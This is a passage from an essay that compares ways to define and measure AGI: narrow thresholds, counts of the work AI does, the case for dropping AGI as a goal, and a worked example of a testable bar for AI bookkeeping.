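Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also recommends naming a specific milestone and explaining why it matters. For example, fully automated AI research could greatly speed up AI progress, and AI that could maintain its own supply of energy and chips would no longer depend on people. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a forum post, suggests that forecasting several earlier levels of capability, along with their order and the gaps between them, may be more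 useful for some decisions.

Narrow thresholds are easier to defend than a single general one. *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI Snake Oil essay about OpenAI's o3 model, makes a good objection to a general threshold, arguing that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety because AI's effects depend on how people adopt and control it. But OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is narrower, changed how the company released Astra. The essay itself supports early warning systems for AI that improves itself.

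Separate thresholds are the best guide to action because each one is tied to a decision. They are still open to abuse if the company being tested judges whether it has reached them. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's leaders make that judgment on the advice of an internal safety group. Anthropic also certifies its own results, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes to its rules.

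### Counting the work that AI does

We could also count the share of paid tasks that AI systems do without human help, instead of testing them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes an early version of this idea, Nils Nilsson's 2005 "employment test", which proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Counting the tasks machines actually do is a stricter standard, since an employer may not use a system that could do the work.

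Two parties would first have to agree on what counts as help, since the definition made a large difference to OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They would also have to choose whether to measure AI's share of tasks or its share of spending. Suppose 100 tasks each cost $10, AI starts doing 40 of them, and competition cuts the price of those 40 to $1 each. AI then does 40% of the tasks but accounts for about 6% of the spending ($40 out of $640).

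The count would be hard to game across a whole economy, and a statistical office could keep it going for decades. But it depends on laws and habits as well as ability. AI Snake Oil gives the example of medical research, where an AI system can't replace the researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people. The essay's main objection is that such a definition can only be judged after AI has spread. Observed outcomes are therefore a reasonable guide for retraining programmes but a poor one for safety, where the warning would come too late.

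### Dropping AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should stop aiming at AGI. They describe six "traps" that the goal makes worse. The shared term makes people seem to agree when they don't. Vague claims are hard to refute, which encourages bad science. Researchers present political choices, such as valuing paid work above other work, as technical ones. They may adopt a goal because of money or luck instead of merit. They can use "generality" to postpone deciding what a system is for. A few wealthy companies set the direction, while most of the people and academic disciplines affected have little say.

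Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider group of people choose them. They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. But they think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the term "AGI" now carries too much hype for careful researchers to rescue it.

Another reply is that a vague aim can still guide people who are far from it, as in Irving's comparison with driving towards a blurred region. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful to point towards when AI programs could each do only one thing. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the arguments over the term as a sign that AGI is close. (A commenter objected that people also disagree about what the second coming will look like, which doesn't mean it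 is near.)

Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, because AI systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. That argument is convincing for researchers choosing what to build next, but specific goals can cause problems too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves suspect that the ARC tests, which are very specific, encourage people to chase high scores. And even if researchers dropped AGI as a goal, the term would remain in company charters, forecasts and bets, and the people who wrote them would still need a way to tell whether AGI has arrived.

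### A bar for one occupation

A narrow bar can combine several of these alternatives. Suppose a network of accountancy firms wants to know whether AI can close the monthly books of small businesses without a person reviewing every file. A professional body that sells no AI could set the bar, run the test and hear appeals.

| Part | Month-end bookkeeping, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | 60 bookkeepers with at least three years' experience, tested in late 2026 without generative AI |
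| Tasks | 400 secret month-ends from randomly chosen firms with fewer than 20 employees, some with missing receipts |
| Conditions | one attempt, 24 hours, standard software, emails to the client allowed, no other human help; only systems and settings on public sale |
| Success | two reviewers who don't know who did the work accept the books; a third settles disagreements |
| Reliability | at least 380 of 400 accepted, with no serious error that the system failed to report |
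| Cost | at most $75 per month-end, including checks and repairs (a bookkeeper charges $150) |
| Expiry | 31 December 2028, or earlier if the tasks leak or tax rules change |

Reviewers accepted 92% of the bookkeepers' own work, which would be 368 out of 400. The pass mark is set higher, at 380, to prevent lucky passes. A system with 356 or fewer acceptances fails, and one with 357 to 379 is ruled "too close to call" and gets a fresh set of tasks. A system exactly as good as the bookkeepers would be too close to call about 97% of the time, while one with a true rate of 96% would pass about seven times in eight. The margin protects clients, but it usually withholds a pass from a system that only equals the bookkeepers, and the professional body would have to defend that choice.

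The rule on serious errors depends on the number of tasks. If a system makes none in n tasks, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below

3 / n

For 400 tasks that is 0.75%, below the bookkeepers' rate of 1%. A client who could accept only one serious error in 1,000 would need a test of about 3,000 tasks.

The cost limit includes the cost of redoing rejected work. If reviewers reject 5% of the system's books and a bookkeeper redoes them at $150 each, that adds $7.50 to the average cost per set of books. This leaves $67.50 of the $75 limit for running the system and checking its work. A system that did perfect bookkeeping for $200 would miss the bar, even though it could do the work.

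This bar settles many of the usual disputes. A company can't claim success by beating trainees, choosing the best of four attempts or testing a model that customers can't buy, and a critic can't demand after a pass that the system also prepare tax returns. If the professional body wants to add tax returns, it has to publish version 2.0 before testing anyone on it, and the earlier pass stays on the record. On Aguilera Briones's criteria, the bar would do well on testability, comparison and stability, but badly on generality, by design.

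The bar leaves other disputes unresolved, including who pays when the system makes a costly mistake. Bookkeepers may be using AI themselves by 2028, and the bar doesn't show whether a bookkeeper with AI would do better than the system alone. A pass wouldn't show whether the system would detect an owner stealing from the business, unless such cases were among the 400. It also wouldn't show how many bookkeepers would lose their jobs, since cheaper bookkeeping might attract small firms that now do their own.

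The bar also can't show that a system is AGI. Someone could set similar bars for a hundred occupations and count how many a system passes, but they would have to decide which occupations to include, how much each one matters and how many passes are enough.
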